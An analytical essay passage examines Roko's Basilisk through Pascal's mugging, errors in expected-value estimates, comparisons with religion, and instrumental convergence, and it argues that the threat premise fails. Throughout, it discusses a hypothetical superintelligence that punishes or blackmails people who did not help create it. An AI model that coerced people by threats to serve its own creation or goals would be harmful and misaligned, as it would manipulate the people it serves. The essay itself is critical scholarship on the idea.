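Philosophers call the problem of the slight hunch Pascal's mugging, and it arises even when the stakes are finite. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from formal versions of Occam's razor, which give a hypothesis a lower probability if it takes a longer program to describe. But a short program can describe an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with about 7.6 trillion 3s in it. Adding an arrow barely lengthens the description, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

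LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* quotes an example in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Someone who always multiplies stakes by probabilities seems obliged to pay. In Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger offers a reward instead. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger only has to promise more than a quadrillion times what the wallet is worth. Pascal sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, so he hands over the wallet.

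A policy of ignoring blackmail solves the five-dollar version but not Bostrom's, according to *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*. The policy would also fail against a Basilisk that promised its helpers paradise and threatened nobody, because refusing threats gives people no reason to turn down a reward. Their ignorance of what an AI would do does give them a reason, since the AI might just as well reward those who had kept out of its way. The inequality still applies if H is the size of the reward, p the chance of a reward for helping and q the chance of a reward for not helping.

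The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* stresses that the term requires very small probabilities as well as very high stakes, so whether the Basilisk qualifies depends on how likely it is. Roko's estimate of one in 500 is not very small, and people insure against less likely losses. But that was an estimate of p, and what matters is how far p exceeds q. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute but realistic chance that an everyday act will affect it. A defender therefore cannot escape the comparison just by pointing out that AI is real and magic is not.

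In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. Anyone who calculates p − q should expect large errors. Suppose the real difference is as likely to be negative as positive, and the error is typically ten times as large as the difference. If both follow a bell curve, someone who calculates a difference of 0.1 percentage points should expect a real difference of only about 0.001 points. With an H of $10 million, that reduces the value of helping from $10,000 to about $100.

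A punishment a hundred times worse would restore the original value, so allowing for error does not completely solve the problem. But the harm cannot grow without limit, because Roko's AI would have to run its punishments on whatever matter and energy it could reach. The five-dollar mugger avoids this limit by claiming powers from outside our universe.

### The likeness to religion

Singler studied the Basilisk as an example of implicit religion, in which commitments that people regard as secular take a religious form. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments, and the tension between this and the community's open atheism. Some forum members saw the connection and said they had first heard the idea in Sunday school. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) builds on her work and describes LessWrong as one of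 many "hubs" of a wider online culture that discusses rapidly advancing AI.

Singler (2016) wrote in *Don't Read This Post* that her paper "will not debate the logic, or validity" of the thought experiment. She wanted to understand how forums like LessWrong draw the boundary between the religious and the secular. Others sometimes use the comparison with religion as an objection to Roko's argument, but a resemblance to religion doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

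A contributor to *The AI Messiah*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about people who distrust an argument because it superficially resembles beliefs they reject. Taken to an extreme, such deference to others' beliefs would give Christianity a 31.1% chance of being the correct religion and Islam a 24.9% chance. The contributor accepts that some distrust is healthy, because people often fall for false arguments.

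The likeness may help explain why p seems larger than q. People who grew up with stories of a god who punishes the unfaithful can easily imagine an AI that does the same, but an AI that punishes its own supporters is harder to imagine. The first AI's familiarity is poor evidence that it is more probable.

### Wanting to exist sooner

The best defence of premise 6 relies on a coarse prediction about what a superintelligence would prefer, and concedes that nobody can foresee its individual decisions. Someone who cannot guess any of a chess program's moves can still expect it to give up a pawn more readily than a queen. Similarly, almost any goal is easier to achieve with an earlier start, so instrumental convergence suggests that almost any superintelligence would rather have existed sooner. If so, more of the possible AIs would have a motive to punish people who stood by than to punish people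 who helped, and p would exceed q.

It is plausible that most goals would make an AI wish it had been built earlier, with exceptions such as an AI that would have preferred a later and safer start. That wish alone does not give it a reason to punish anyone. We can predict that an AI would gather energy because having more energy would help it achieve its goals. But punishing people in 2060 cannot make the AI start earlier, so a defender of the Basilisk has to add a logical decision theory and a link between the AI's policy and what people in 2010 expected.

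That link makes the defence circular. The AI has a motive to punish only if people foresee that it will, and they can foresee it only if the AI has a motive. Two outcomes are consistent with this. People might expect punishment and donate more, and the AI might then follow through on the policy that persuaded them. Or people might expect no punishment, and the AI would leave them alone because the threat had gained it nothing. The AI wishes it had existed sooner in both cases, so knowing this doesn't help anyone work out which case they are in. So far the evidence fits the second better, since nobody has shown that fear of the Basilisk increased donations.

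An AI that wanted help could also adopt many different policies, such as rewarding its helpers, punishing only those who had actively opposed it, or bluffing. Roko's rule about whom the AI punishes is a very specific prediction to draw from such a general motive.

The coarse prediction also doesn't specify which AI people should help. A superintelligence that is glad it arrived early may still not welcome help given to a rival. If two companies are competing, a gift to one makes the other's AI less likely. A defender of the Basilisk could answer that future AIs would agree to punish anyone who helped none of them, since each would gain from the policy. Perhaps some would, but that is a further prediction about how superintelligences bargain, and an AI with humane values would have little reason to join such an agreement.

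The Basilisk's fame might raise p slightly, because the people who build AI have heard of this threat and few have heard of its opposites. A frightened engineer might build the AI hoping to be spared, like the engineers in the Sci Phi Journal story. But an engineer who could choose the AI's policy would have no reason to choose one that threatened engineers.

### How much foresight the threat needs

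Roko's argument is inconsistent with the strong unpredictability claim. If people before the singularity can know nothing about what comes after it, premise 6 is false and the threat gives them no reason to comply. They could still have reason to be afraid, because they could not rule out that an AI would torture them for giving too little, for giving too much, or for reasons unrelated to anything they did.

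Vinge's milder claim is that superhuman minds are only harder to understand than anything before them. If so, people can know something about what such a mind will do, and unpredictability alone does not defeat the Basilisk. The argument then depends on its other premises.

Premise 6 requires a forecast of how the AI will treat one particular group, and knowing what a superintelligence wants, and that it will probably get it, would not be enough to make that forecast. Such forecasts could improve as the machine gets closer to being built. The first people to know enough about its reasoning would probably be its builders, who could also change its goals before they switched it on, as Roko wanted. For the threat to work, people have to understand the AI well enough to fear its policy but be unable to prevent it. Employees of a company in a race might be in that position if they saw the danger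 in a design and expected a rival to build it anyway, but a donor in 2010 had no design to examine.
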